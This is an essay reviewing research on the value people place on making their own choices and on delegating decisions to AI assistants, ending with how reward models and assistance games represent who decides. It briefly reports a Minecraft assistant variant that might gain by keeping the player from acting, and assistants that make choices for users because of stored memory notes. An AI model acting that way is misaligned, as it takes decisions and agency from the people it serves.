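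In another 1976 experiment, Richard Schulz tested whether elderly people in a retirement home benefited from controlling students' visits or just from being able to predict them. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, while others were only told in advance. These two groups did about equally well, and both did better than residents whose visitors came unannounced or who had no visitors. Knowing when to expect company seems to have helped, with no clear extra benefit from deciding it. In a later follow-up, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that both groups had declined sharply after the visits ended, which suggests that giving people something good and then withdrawing it may harm them whether or not they controlled it.

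### Small choices and motivation

The experimental evidence on motivation is much better. In 2008, Patall and colleagues combined 41 studies of choice, and Ryan and colleagues summarise the results. The main outcome was *intrinsic motivation*, the inclination to do something for its own sake. Researchers often measure it by how long people continue an activity once they are free to stop.

Choice increased intrinsic motivation, with a correlation of 0.15. This is a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the average person with a choice was more motivated than roughly 62 per cent of the people without one. The effects on effort (0.11) and learning (0.05) were smaller. Choice had a larger effect on preference for challenging tasks (0.33), but only three studies measured that. Two studies of creativity found no clear effect.

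These correlations are well below the 0.46 correlation between autonomy and well-being. The comparison is rough, because a choice in an experiment may take a minute, while a person's sense of autonomy builds up over years. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat 0.46 as a measure of how much people benefit from choosing.

Choices irrelevant to the task, such as which colour of pen to use or what music to exercise to, increased motivation most. Patall and colleagues suggest that people express their identity through such choices. Ryan and colleagues find this plausible but admit that their theory doesn't specifically explain it. Choice helped less when it took a lot of effort, as with decisions with important consequences, and when the experimenters also offered rewards. People may therefore get a good part of the motivational benefit from decisions that hardly affect their lives, and the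 average of 0.15 could overstate what they gain from important ones.

### Gains and losses

*Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people like a result more when they have chosen it. In the first experiment, 79 students played a salesperson who received instructions from two on-screen managers. One told them things like "You're free to handle this however you like." The other told them which option to pick and made them repeat the trial until they obeyed. The computer set the payoffs at random and made them identical under both managers. After each sale, the students rated their satisfaction with the outcome on a nine-point scale.

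When participants gained money, their average rating was 7.14 if they had chosen and 6.59 if they had followed orders. When they lost money, the ratings were 2.43 and 2.26, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 108 students drew cards worth 1 to 9 dollars after learning that most people averaged 5. On an eleven-point scale, choosing added 0.72 points to satisfaction with cards worth more than 5 dollars and 0.23 points for cards worth less. This time the smaller difference was also statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, choice did not influence satisfaction with losses. It would be more accurate to say that, across the two experiments, choice affected satisfaction with losses about a third as much as satisfaction with gains.

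DeCaro and colleagues suggest this happens because people who are losing money think about the money and care less about who made the decision. The rating scale could also explain it. Ratings of losses were already close to the bottom, which left less room for a bossy manager to push them lower.

In some trials of the first experiment, a computer picked the option at random for 64 of the students. With one exception, their satisfaction in those trials did not differ significantly from their satisfaction under either manager. An order from a manager may therefore lower people's satisfaction more than merely lacking a choice does, much as people paid more to avoid having a stranger decide for them than to avoid having a coin flip decide.

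At the end of the second experiment, students picked which manager they would rather work for. The manager who let them choose always paid less. That manager was preferred by 64 per cent of students when the difference was 1 dollar, 36 per cent when it was 2 dollars and 7 per cent when it was 8. Students were also less willing to give up pay for choice when both offers were below the usual 5 dollars. People who are short of money may therefore want choice less and benefit less from it.

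### Too many options

In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that a grocery store sold more jam when it offered shoppers fewer kinds to taste. Of the people who stopped at a table with 24 jams, 3 per cent bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at a table with six. Psychologists call this *choice overload*, and the finding became a popular argument that modern life gives people more choice than is good for them.

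The finding that extra options put people off has not replicated as a general rule. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in 2010 and found an average effect of almost zero. Some of the experiments had found that extra options put people off, while others had found that people did better with more. In 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman analysed 99 experimental results to look for a pattern in these differences. They found that large selections cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they want to decide with little effort.

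A traveller looking at four hundred hotels on a Sunday night may meet all four conditions. But in overload experiments, people given the short list still choose for themselves. The experiments therefore support cutting the list to six hotels, but they provide little evidence about whether someone else should pick one of them.

### Decisions people wish someone else had made

Choosing can also hurt when there are only two options. DeCaro and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which Beattie and colleagues asked people to imagine having to decide which of two sick children would die because there was enough bone marrow for only one. Most (82 per cent) preferred to leave the decision to fate, for example to which child was a biological match.

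*Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) draws on interviews with American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents usually had to make the decision, whereas in France the doctors usually made it. The American parents had more negative feelings about what had happened, including guilt and doubt about whether they had done the right thing.

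France and the United States differ in more than who decides, so the interviews alone cannot show that deciding caused the distress. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which people imagined being such a parent. Those who imagined making the decision themselves felt worse than those who imagined a doctor making the same decision. Because the outcome was the same in both cases, the intrinsic value of choosing was negative. The researchers attribute this to the feeling of having personally caused the death. Yet participants also resented giving up the decision.

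Guilt of this kind cannot explain why more than a quarter of people would pay to hand over a choice between two lotteries.

### When choosing helps

Two papers by Botti and McGill, which Botti and colleagues describe in their review, help explain why the results vary so much. In experiments from 2006, some participants chose an option and others received the same option without choosing. Choosing made people more satisfied if they had enough information to see how the options differed in quality, but made no difference if the options looked alike to them. In experiments from 2011, choosing increased satisfaction when the researchers presented the choice as a matter of pleasure, but not as a practical need. Botti and colleagues explain that someone meeting a practical need is trying to get the right answer, and so feels less free.

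The 2006 result sits awkwardly with the lottery experiments, in which people paid to choose between two options that they liked equally. If choosing between such options does nothing for satisfaction, some of them paid for something that did them no good. (The lotteries did look different, however, with different prizes and odds, so the two cases are not quite the same.)

Choosing seems most likely to help when a person can see how the options differ, expects to like at least one of them, is expressing her own taste and doesn't have to work too hard. Planning a holiday usually fits this description. Choosing seems to make little difference when the options look alike or when she only wants the correct one, such as the right replacement battery for her phone. It is most likely to harm her when every option is terrible and she will feel responsible for the one she picks. A daughter choosing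 between two operations for her father may be in that position, so if she wishes the surgeon would decide, she would probably be better off if he or she did.

Effort is the best-supported of these conditions, because two meta-analyses found that demanding choices bring smaller benefits or more trouble. The difference between gains and losses appeared in both experiments by DeCaro and colleagues, but narrowly missed statistical significance in an earlier one by Leotti and Delgado. The evidence that choosing helps more with pleasures than with practical needs comes from a single team. Most of the evidence on tragic choices comes from people who only imagined making them.

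## What people keep and what they hand over when the delegate is an AI

In most laboratory studies of choice, a person who gives up a decision leaves it to a stranger, a manager or a coin toss. An AI delegate is different because it may decide better than she would, and she may not believe it. This makes it harder to separate the value she places on deciding from her doubts about the AI.

### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

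In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three. Each player had chips in several colours and a private value for each colour, so red chips might be worth a lot to one player and little to another. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as three green chips for seven red ones, and the other two decided in private whether to accept. Each game ended after nine turns, and players' average gain across games determined their bonus. Because a good swap helps both sides, the group's total gain could be large or small.

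Every group played three games in random order, each with a different AI assistant. An *advisor* recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. Players could decline help on any turn. All three assistants used the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

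Afterwards, 44 per cent of the players said they would prefer the advisor if they played again, and 19 per cent said the delegate. Yet only the delegate raised the group's gains by a statistically significant amount. Zhu and colleagues compared their results with those of 72 groups from an earlier study, who had played without AI and achieved about 54 per cent of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points. The p-value was 0.033, but it rose to 0.10 after a correction for testing three assistants, so the effect could still be luck.

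| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Players who would prefer it next time | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Proposals made with its help | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Change in group gain (percentage points) | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, proposed with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, proposed without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21.4 per cent of players wanted no assistant.

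### What people did to the AI's proposals

The model was the same in every game, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what people did with its output, which they call a "human filter". When players asked the advisor for a proposal, they changed it 29 per cent of the time before sending it, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. After hearing from the coach, they revised their own draft only 30.5 per cent of the time. They could not scale back the delegate's offers. People in this game tend to prefer cautious swaps that look fair, such as one chip for one chip, and a group that sticks to these misses some of the best trades.

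Editing seems to explain only a small part of the gap in gain per trade between delegate and advisor games. Trades that began with the advisor's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, almost as much as the delegate's 3.29, even though people had edited some of them. The difference was larger for trades that players proposed without help, which averaged 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in advisor games. Allowing for the number of trades of each kind, these unaided proposals account for more than four-fifths of the gap. Players didn't bypass the advisor more often than they bypassed the delegate.

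People made better proposals by hand when a delegate was available. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved the bargaining for everyone, and that the advisor didn't have the same effect because people edited its recommendations. They also acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have preferred to play by hand when the only alternative was to give up the move. Their good trades would then count as unaided trades in the delegate games. Time pressure is another possible cause. Players had 60 seconds per proposal and the model took more than 10 seconds to reply, which was a bigger handicap for those who still had to read a recommendation and decide what to do with it.

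### A wish for control or distrust of AI

Zhu and colleagues discuss two explanations for the advisor's popularity. People may pay a premium for control, as they did when they bet on their own quiz answers. Or they may show *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and in 2018 that they will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers even slightly. Zhu and colleagues consider algorithm aversion the simpler explanation.

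The players didn't know how much they might lose by keeping control, because the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played. Those who preferred the advisor may have lost nothing. In the delegate games, players who never let the AI make a proposal ended up with about 22 per cent of the group's largest possible gain, and those who did let it ended up with about 20 per cent. This doesn't show that delegating was a mistake, because skilled players may have chosen not to delegate.

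The players' own explanations don't show whether they valued choosing for its own sake. Among those who chose the advisor, the most common reason was that it was effective. Those who wanted no AI mostly cited control or trust, but the researchers had put these in a single category. It includes both a player who was glad to have "full control" and one who wrote "I don't trust AI bots". The first may value deciding for its own sake, while the second has an instrumental reason, since they expect the AI to produce a worse result.

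Some direct evidence suggests that distrust plays a part. Players who trusted AI more before the game used it more, with a correlation of about 0.25, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Algorithm aversion, however, describes people's behavior without explaining it. Someone may want to edit an AI's proposal because she expects to improve it or because she wants it to be hers.

Studies of overriding have the same ambiguity. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants acted as competing firms and could set their own prices or leave this to a self-learning algorithm. Delegation rates ranged from 45 to 86 per cent, and participants relied on the algorithm more when they could override it. An override protects a firm from bad prices and also preserves its right to decide, so participants may have valued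 it because they distrusted the algorithm or because they wanted control.

In two experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, asked people separately about delegating to an AI and to a human. People delegated too little to both, even after they learned that the delegates performed better. Distrust of AI in particular can't explain why people also held back from human delegates. They may still have doubted what the researchers told them about performance, though, so a general belief that "I would do it better" remains possible. Schaap, a researcher quoted in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), argues that earlier studies often compared humans and computers unfairly, for instance by setting an empathetic doctor against a robot good at sums. When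 Schaap's team presented humans and computers in the same way, people preferred whichever gave them the best returns or the most control.

An experiment could separate these motives by asking a traveller what she would pay to choose between two hotels that she likes equally, rather than let an AI, a stranger or a coin pick. Freundt, Herz and Kopp ran a similar test with lotteries. If she only thinks that AI is bad at choosing hotels, she should pay nothing, because she would be equally happy with either hotel. If she values making the choice herself, she should pay even when the alternative is a coin. If she dislikes having an AI decide for her, she should pay more to keep the choice from the AI than from the coin.

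In a second round, the hotels would differ in quality, and the traveller would estimate how often the AI picks the better one, before and after seeing its record. Any extra payment that disappears when she sees a good record would have been due to distrust. *Measuring preferences for algorithms* (2024) already provides part of the method. It describes how to measure people's willingness to cede control to an algorithm by varying what they earn for doing so.

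### Handing over the work but not the last word

The bargaining players used AI for 43 to 55 per cent of their proposals, depending on the assistant, but for only 26 to 29 per cent of their replies to other people's proposals. When the coach commented on a reply, players kept their original answer 96 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues put this down to replies being simpler, which is probably part of the reason, since saying yes or no takes less work than composing a good offer. But a reply also settles the matter, so relying less on AI for replies meant that players kept the power to commit themselves.

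Some people describe the same division when they imagine an AI agent in daily life. Wheeler and colleagues presented 45 possible uses in nine areas, from recipes to emotional support, and each respondent judged one use from each area. Those who wanted at least a little automation then described how the AI should do the task. One person wanted it to find an appointment time but to "ask for my approval before confirming". In 48 per cent of the usable answers, people wanted the AI to do the task or produce the result itself, and in 66 per cent they wanted it to help or work alongside them. Both figures include the 26 per cent in which people wanted both.

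Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps final authority. The distinction is useful because an assistant can compare every flight to Lisbon without having the right to buy a ticket. But people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8 per cent of answers. That figure probably understates how many want such a right, since the question was about how the AI should perform the task and many people may have taken their own authority for granted. Asking people directly who should have final authority would provide much better evidence.

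The largest survey on paid work is *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations and 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers leaned towards having an AI do the whole task for 46.1 per cent of tasks. They also rated each task on a five-point scale of human involvement, from none to continuous, as did 52 AI experts. Workers rated human involvement higher than the experts did for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same for 26.9 per cent, and lower for about a quarter. In 47 of the occupations, workers' most common rating was an equal partnership.

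Shao and colleagues interpret the gap as a wish for more human agency than is technically necessary, but the survey's wording doesn't quite support that. It asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a worker who answered "considerable" may want a say, or may just think AI would do the job badly. The experts were also rating the AI agents of early 2025, and agents have become far more capable since then. Workers' answers should have moved towards less human involvement if they were mainly judging what AI could do, and changed much less if they were expressing a wish to take part.

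### Eating with a robot

For people who cannot feed themselves, keeping control takes effort at every meal. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues invited ten people with limited mobility to eat fruit from a robotic arm. In the least automated version, the user chose how the fork pierced the fruit, the angle at which it approached and when it came. In other versions, the robot took over one of these decisions. Users had also tried a fully automatic version, in which they only named the fruit.

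The ten participants agreed that choosing everything took more effort than the automatic version, but showed no clear preference for letting the robot take over one of the decisions. With so few people, only a large difference would have shown up. Their comments are more revealing than their ratings. One man with almost complete paralysis wanted to give a single command and have the robot "decide everything else" except its speed, which he wanted to control himself. He also said that everything he could do on his own was very important to him, but he didn't consider choosing the fork's angle necessary for eating independently.

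In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested a later robot with whole meals. Six users rated it above their human caregivers for deciding what to eat next, getting a bite when they wanted it and feeling independent. Yet a typical bite took between one minute and nearly two and a half minutes, compared with less than 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Here automation gave people more control because it replaced another person's decisions rather than their own. One user, who also helped to develop the system, used it at home for ten meals over five days. He found it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself even if it took three times as long, and he could imagine leaving half an hour between bites without guilt, since nobody would be waiting to feed him.

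He didn't want control over everything, however. When the researchers discussed letting him adjust the robot's internal map of its surroundings, he answered, "Totally automate that." When the robot had trouble finding his face, he steered the fork himself, and then worked out a starting position from which one press of a button would bring it to his mouth. That preserved his control over the moment of each bite while removing nearly all the work. (As a co-developer he had reason to like the robot, and nobody should generalise from one man, but few studies have observed this trade-off over several days.)

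### Which decisions people keep

Trust in the AI matters most to how much people hand over. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, each extra point of trust tripled the odds that someone would choose a higher level of automation (an odds ratio of 3.03), while each extra point of worry about a less fulfilling life cut them by 20 per cent. Among the workers who voiced worries to Shao and colleagues, 45 per cent mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability, and only 16 per cent mentioned a lack of human qualities, which included concerns about creative control and a say in decisions. Much of people's apparent attachment to choosing is therefore probably an expectation that the AI will do poorly, and it should fade as assistants improve and people notice.

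Workers were also somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and tasks whose loss might put them out of work (−0.22). Workers in arts, design and media welcomed automation for only 17.1 per cent of tasks, and several were happy for an AI to organise their projects but not to create anything. The most common reason for wanting a task automated was to free up time for more valuable work.

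People also prefer to handle intimate matters themselves. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues used a scale from 0 for no automation to 4 for complete automation. The average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where nearly a third of answers rejected automation altogether. Trust in AI was also lowest in that area, so it is hard to tell whether people were reluctant because the matter was intimate or because they distrusted the AI.

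Evidence is mixed on whether people want more control when the stakes are high. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), people who imagined robots doing household tasks wanted more control when the risk was high, for example when the robot was making a snack for a child with allergies. In the survey of 45 uses, however, neither a task's effect on a person's own identity or well-being nor its effect on people she cared about predicted how much automation she wanted, once the model accounted for trust and other factors. Perhaps high stakes matter mainly because they raise the level of trust people require.

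In the study by Yang and colleagues, people's sense of agency depended on whether the robot acted by itself and on whether a third party had programmed or operated it. Users who had programmed the robot themselves largely kept their sense of agency, although it acted without them. This fits the earlier finding that people pay more to avoid leaving a decision to a stranger than to a coin flip. It also suggests that people could feel in control under a *standing delegation*, a general permission for an assistant to decide matters of a certain kind until the person withdraws it. For example, a traveller who told her assistant to book any direct flight under 200 euros might not feel that it had taken the decision from her when it booked one.

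### Where wishes and behaviour differ

People's stated preferences about AI assistants are an imperfect guide to how they use them. In the bargaining game, more than twice as many players preferred the advisor as preferred the delegate, but players used the advisor for 55 per cent of their proposals and the delegate for 49 per cent. Someone who ranks the delegate second may still use it on half her turns, so a designer who looked only at stated preferences would have overestimated how much people object to an AI acting for them.

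People can also use AI less than their stated wishes would suggest. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use of the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. They interpret this as unmet demand, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those occupations, and a chatbot of that time could not have completed many of the tasks. What people most want to automate can also differ from what they would pay most for. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, travel was the area people most wanted to automate, yet the median respondent would pay only 5 dollars for a single use there, compared with 15 dollars for help at work.

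People may also not know what they want to hand over until they have tried it. The man who took the feeding robot home for five days had hoped to work while it fed him breakfast. But he had to watch the robot, and he could not dictate to his computer while chewing. By the end of the trial, he had decided that eating was worth his attention.

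## Representing who decides in a learned reward

The man with the feeding robot wanted to keep some decisions and hand over others, and after five days he had changed his mind about breakfast. Training can take account of wishes like his only if the assistant's reward contains a term that depends on who decides. The simplest such reward is

$$r(x, c) = V(x) + d \cdot c,$$

where $x$ is the result, $V(x)$ is how good the person finds it, $c$ is 1 if the person decides and 0 if the assistant does, and $d$ is the intrinsic value of choosing. (In the formula for the Lisbon holiday, $d$ stood for the decider. From here on it is a number, the same one that the second bracket of that formula gave.)

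Freundt and colleagues use this form for their lotteries, minus the price of choosing. They start with a version in which the value of deciding can vary with the result, then use a constant $d$ mainly to keep the calculations manageable. A constant is probably too simple, because in experiments by DeCaro and colleagues, choosing added about three times as much to people's satisfaction with gains as with losses. We can also infer from behaviour only the difference in value between deciding and delegating, so a $d$ measured when people delegated to a stranger or a coin may be wrong when they delegate to an AI.

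### Why ordinary comparisons cannot reveal it

The comparison model behind most reward models gives the probability that a person prefers the first of two options as $1/(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$, or $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ for short. Suppose that the same party decided in both options, so that both have the same $c$. Then

$$r_1 - r_2 = [V(x_1) + d \cdot c] - [V(x_2) + d \cdot c] = V(x_1) - V(x_2),$$

and $d$ has cancelled. If Lisbon scores 2 and Norway scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer Lisbon 73 per cent of the time. It makes that prediction whether the traveller planned both trips or the assistant booked both, and whether $d$ is 5, 0 or −5.

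A million comparisons of this kind would give a very precise estimate of the difference between Lisbon and Norway but no information about $d$. During training, each comparison moves the estimate of $d$ by an amount proportional to $c_1 - c_2$, which is zero, so the estimate stays at its starting value. A large neural network has no separate parameter for $d$, so its scores for a holiday she chose and one she didn't would depend on how it happened to generalise from other examples.

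Statisticians call this a problem of *identifiability*. The standard model uses only differences between scores, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a reward model can meaningfully compare two kinds of response only if the training comparisons connect them. Suppose people compare self-planned holidays only with each other, and assistant-planned holidays only with each other. Adding 50 points to every score in one group would then fit the data just as well, so the data can't determine $d$, which is the offset between the two groups.

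Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many sources of data leave the reward ambiguous even when the data are infinite, but add that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. A program that can only rank holidays for a traveller to choose from could safely ignore $d$, but an assistant that can either ask her or book a holiday itself can't, because $d$ may determine which it should do.

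Some of the pairs that people judge do differ in $c$. One response may ask the traveller which week she prefers while the other books a week. If the first response leaves the decision to her, the probability is $\sigma(V(x_1) - V(x_2) + d)$, so $d$ affects the data. But such pairs rarely differ only in $c$. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that the conversations people compare usually differ only in the assistant's last message, so a question is compared with a finished piece of work. A judge who prefers the finished work may like being spared a decision, or may just think that a question is a poor answer.

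### When to leave a decision with the person

If the assistant knew $d$, it could work out when to step back. Call the holiday the traveller would pick $p$ and the one the assistant would pick $a$, as before, and let $e$ be the effort of choosing, on the same scale as $V$. If she decides, she gets $V(p) + d - e$. If the assistant decides, she gets $V(a)$. She is better off deciding when

$$d > [V(a) - V(p)] + e.$$

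The term in brackets is the *outcome gap*, which is how much better the result should be if the assistant decides. So the intrinsic value of choosing has to exceed the outcome gap plus the effort.

With a gap of 8 and an effort of 2 on a scale of 100, the threshold is 10. The table applies the rule to people with three different values of $d$. The values and the shares of people are modelled on the three groups in the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues, but they are only illustrative, because a percentage of a lottery's value is a poor guide to points on a scale for holidays.

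| Intrinsic value of choosing ($d$) | Share of people | Gain from deciding oneself, gap of 8 | Gain from deciding oneself, gap of 15 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| +14 | 54% | +4 | −3 |
| 0 | 19% | −10 | −17 |
| −9 | 27% | −19 | −26 |

With a gap of 8, the assistant should leave the choice only to people whose $d$ is 14. But the average $d$ in this population is about 5, which is below the threshold, so an assistant built on the average decides for everyone, including a majority who would each be 4 points better off choosing for themselves. This is still the best policy for a developer who has to treat everyone alike, because letting everyone choose would leave them 5 points worse off on average. Knowing each person's $d$ would add about 2 points per decision, averaged over the population.

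With a gap of 15, the assistant should decide even for the people who value choosing most, because it has improved while their desire to choose has stayed the same. A reward of this form treats deciding for oneself as one good among several, so a large enough difference in results can outweigh it. Someone who regards choosing as a right would reject this trade-off altogether.

The rule can also leave the decision to the traveller when she would much rather not make it. If she would pick a holiday 12 points better than the assistant would, perhaps because the assistant knows little about her, the threshold falls to −10, so she should decide even if her $d$ is −9.

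The assistant can also narrow the gap by advising her. Suppose it shows her its best few plans and explains how they differ. Her own pick might then be only 3 points worse than the assistant's, and the effort might fall to 1. The threshold would drop from 10 to 4, so someone with a $d$ of 5 should now choose for herself. An assistant that can only decide or stay silent would therefore take over more decisions than it would if it could also advise.

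### Learning the value from people

Comparisons can reveal $d$ if they hold the result constant and vary only who decided. The traveller might compare two accounts of the same week in Lisbon, one in which she picked it from a list and one in which the assistant booked it. $V$ is the same in both accounts, so it cancels. The probability that she prefers the account in which she chose is then $\sigma(d)$, which is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive.

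But she has to believe that the results are equal. If she assumes that the assistant's booking has a hidden flaw, her answer also reflects distrust. Choosing for herself also took an evening of work, so her answer measures $d$ minus the burden of that work unless both accounts give the same length of time. And she may barely notice who decided. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate how much people value something from how much attention they pay to it and which answer they give by default. If 62 per cent of answers favour the account in which the person chose, the log-odds are 0.49. This fits a $d$ of 0.49 in people who pay full attention, a $d$ of nearly 2 in people who pay a quarter as much, or a $d$ of zero in people who tend to favour whichever account sounds more polite. Collecting more answers or using a larger network would not distinguish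 between these explanations.

Prices would help with the scale, since in the lottery experiment they put $d$ in the same units as the prizes. But measuring one person's $d$ for one kind of decision took twenty questions. If an assistant asked that many questions before every new kind of task, answering them would take much of the effort the assistant was meant to save the user.

A separate estimate for each person and kind of decision would avoid the averaging in the worked example. Reward models ordinarily average people's preferences. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, trained a single reward model on groups with different preferences, in a controlled, noise-free setting, and found that the majority's preferences dominated. Learning each group's preferences separately raised accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent and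 narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. However, developers can't always identify the groups from the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify the types of people in a mixed crowd, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Separating preferences is easier for a personal assistant, because each answer comes from a known user.

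But it will have few answers from any one person, so it has to generalise from one matter to another. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) attempts this for cars. In a survey, 126 people indicated how much autonomy they wanted an in-car agent to have in 14 functions and rated the functions on characteristics such as safety risk and privacy. A design tool uses these characteristics to predict the preferred level of autonomy for new functions. The same approach could predict $d$ for a hotel booking from what someone wants for flights and restaurants. However, the amount of autonomy people want an agent to have is not $d$. A driver may refuse to let the car overtake because she expects it to overtake badly, and that reason belongs in the outcome gap. If the assistant counted her refusal as $d$, it would keep leaving overtaking to her even after the car had become better at it than she was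 and she no longer minded letting it.

Personal estimates can also go wrong in the opposite direction. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how assistants use stored notes about a user in 20 scenarios that each called for a choice. With neutral notes, at most 3 per cent of answers told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. Such answers were more common when the notes suggested that the user liked brevity, and a planted preference had the strongest effect. A wish for brevity is poor evidence of a low $d$, yet a user who once asked for shorter emails could find an assistant making choices for her and not see why, because the note stays in its memory.

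Developers also have to decide who supplies the ratings. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a judge reads a summary of the user's goal and assesses whether the assistant addressed it. This judge has no stake in who made the decisions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares rewards from outside judges like this one with rewards from the simulated user in the conversation. The simulated user's rewards produced better assistants and took much less computation. This is only weak evidence that the affected person is the better source, because the simulated user was a language model and the test was a checklist of what a good response should contain.

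Outside judges may also have firm views about who ought to decide. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives models credit for handing back important life decisions, such as whether to quit a job, even when the user cites stress and asks the model to decide. It justifies this partly on the grounds that current models should not make such decisions after one short exchange, which is a claim about the outcome gap. The benchmark also aims to keep users the source of their own actions. A reward based on it would in effect assign a high $d$ to everyone, including people for whom it is negative.

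Ratings from the affected person avoid that problem but mix $d$ with the result. A traveller back from a wonderful week will probably rate everything about it highly, including how it was decided. In small matters where the outcome gap is close to zero, an assistant could separate the two by choosing at random whether to ask her or act, then comparing her later ratings. If her ratings vary by about two points from one decision to the next, she would have to rate roughly 250 decisions of each kind to reliably show a half-point difference, which is about the difference choosing made in the experiments by DeCaro and colleagues.

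### Assistance games

An *assistance game* gives $d$ a place in the objective without requiring anyone to know it in advance. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a human and a robot. At the start, chance draws a set of hidden parameters $\theta$, which describe what the human wants and which only the human sees. On each turn both players act, and both receive the same reward

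$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ the human's action and $a^R$ the robot's. The robot therefore does well only if the human does well by her own standards, and it has to work out what those are from what she does.

In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples. The hidden parameter is the value of a paperclip to her, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 minus that. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that saw her make two staples could conclude that she much prefers them and make 90 more, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, to signal that she values them about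 equally.

Her choice matters a great deal in this game, but only because the robot learns from it, so its value disappears once the robot knows what she likes. An assistant that asks questions only because it is uncertain will stop asking when it becomes certain, as with the perfect predictor that booked Lisbon.

Including $d$ among the hidden parameters changes this. The definition permits it, because the reward takes both players' actions as inputs and can be higher when the human's action settles the matter. A robot that knew exactly how she valued paperclips would then still leave the choice to her whenever $d$ exceeded the gap plus the effort. It could learn $d$ as it learns everything else, by observing which decisions she takes back. (The definition records who acted, which isn't always who decided. Someone who carries out an assistant's plan step by step performs every action and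 may have decided nothing.)

The systems that researchers have built don't use this freedom. In the original example, the reward counts paperclips and staples, no matter who made them. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a much larger game, in which it helps a player build a house in Minecraft without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans the player is following. Each correct block earns one point and each wrong block loses one, no matter who placed it. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. People who played with it rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

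Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer human actions as success, which is right for somebody who wants a finished house. But many people play Minecraft because they like building, and a reward that depends only on the house leaves out what they lose when the assistant builds the roof. Less effort doesn't always mean more satisfaction. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a result in which people were more satisfied on average when steering a robot by hand than when it worked fully automatically, although steering took much more effort.

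In one variant of the Minecraft assistant, $d$ has the wrong sign. To give the assistant a clearer signal, the researchers tried rewarding it only for blocks it placed itself. A correct block then earned one point if the assistant placed it and nothing if the player did, so $d$ was effectively −1 for every block. The researchers warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the player from acting.

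Their plan for language models is also to judge results. The human's and assistant's messages would be the actions in the game, and another language model would check at the end of the conversation whether the task was complete. Ordinary training on single replies discourages the assistant from asking questions when the task is unclear. This plan would give it a reason to ask them, but no reason to ask about a choice it could guess.

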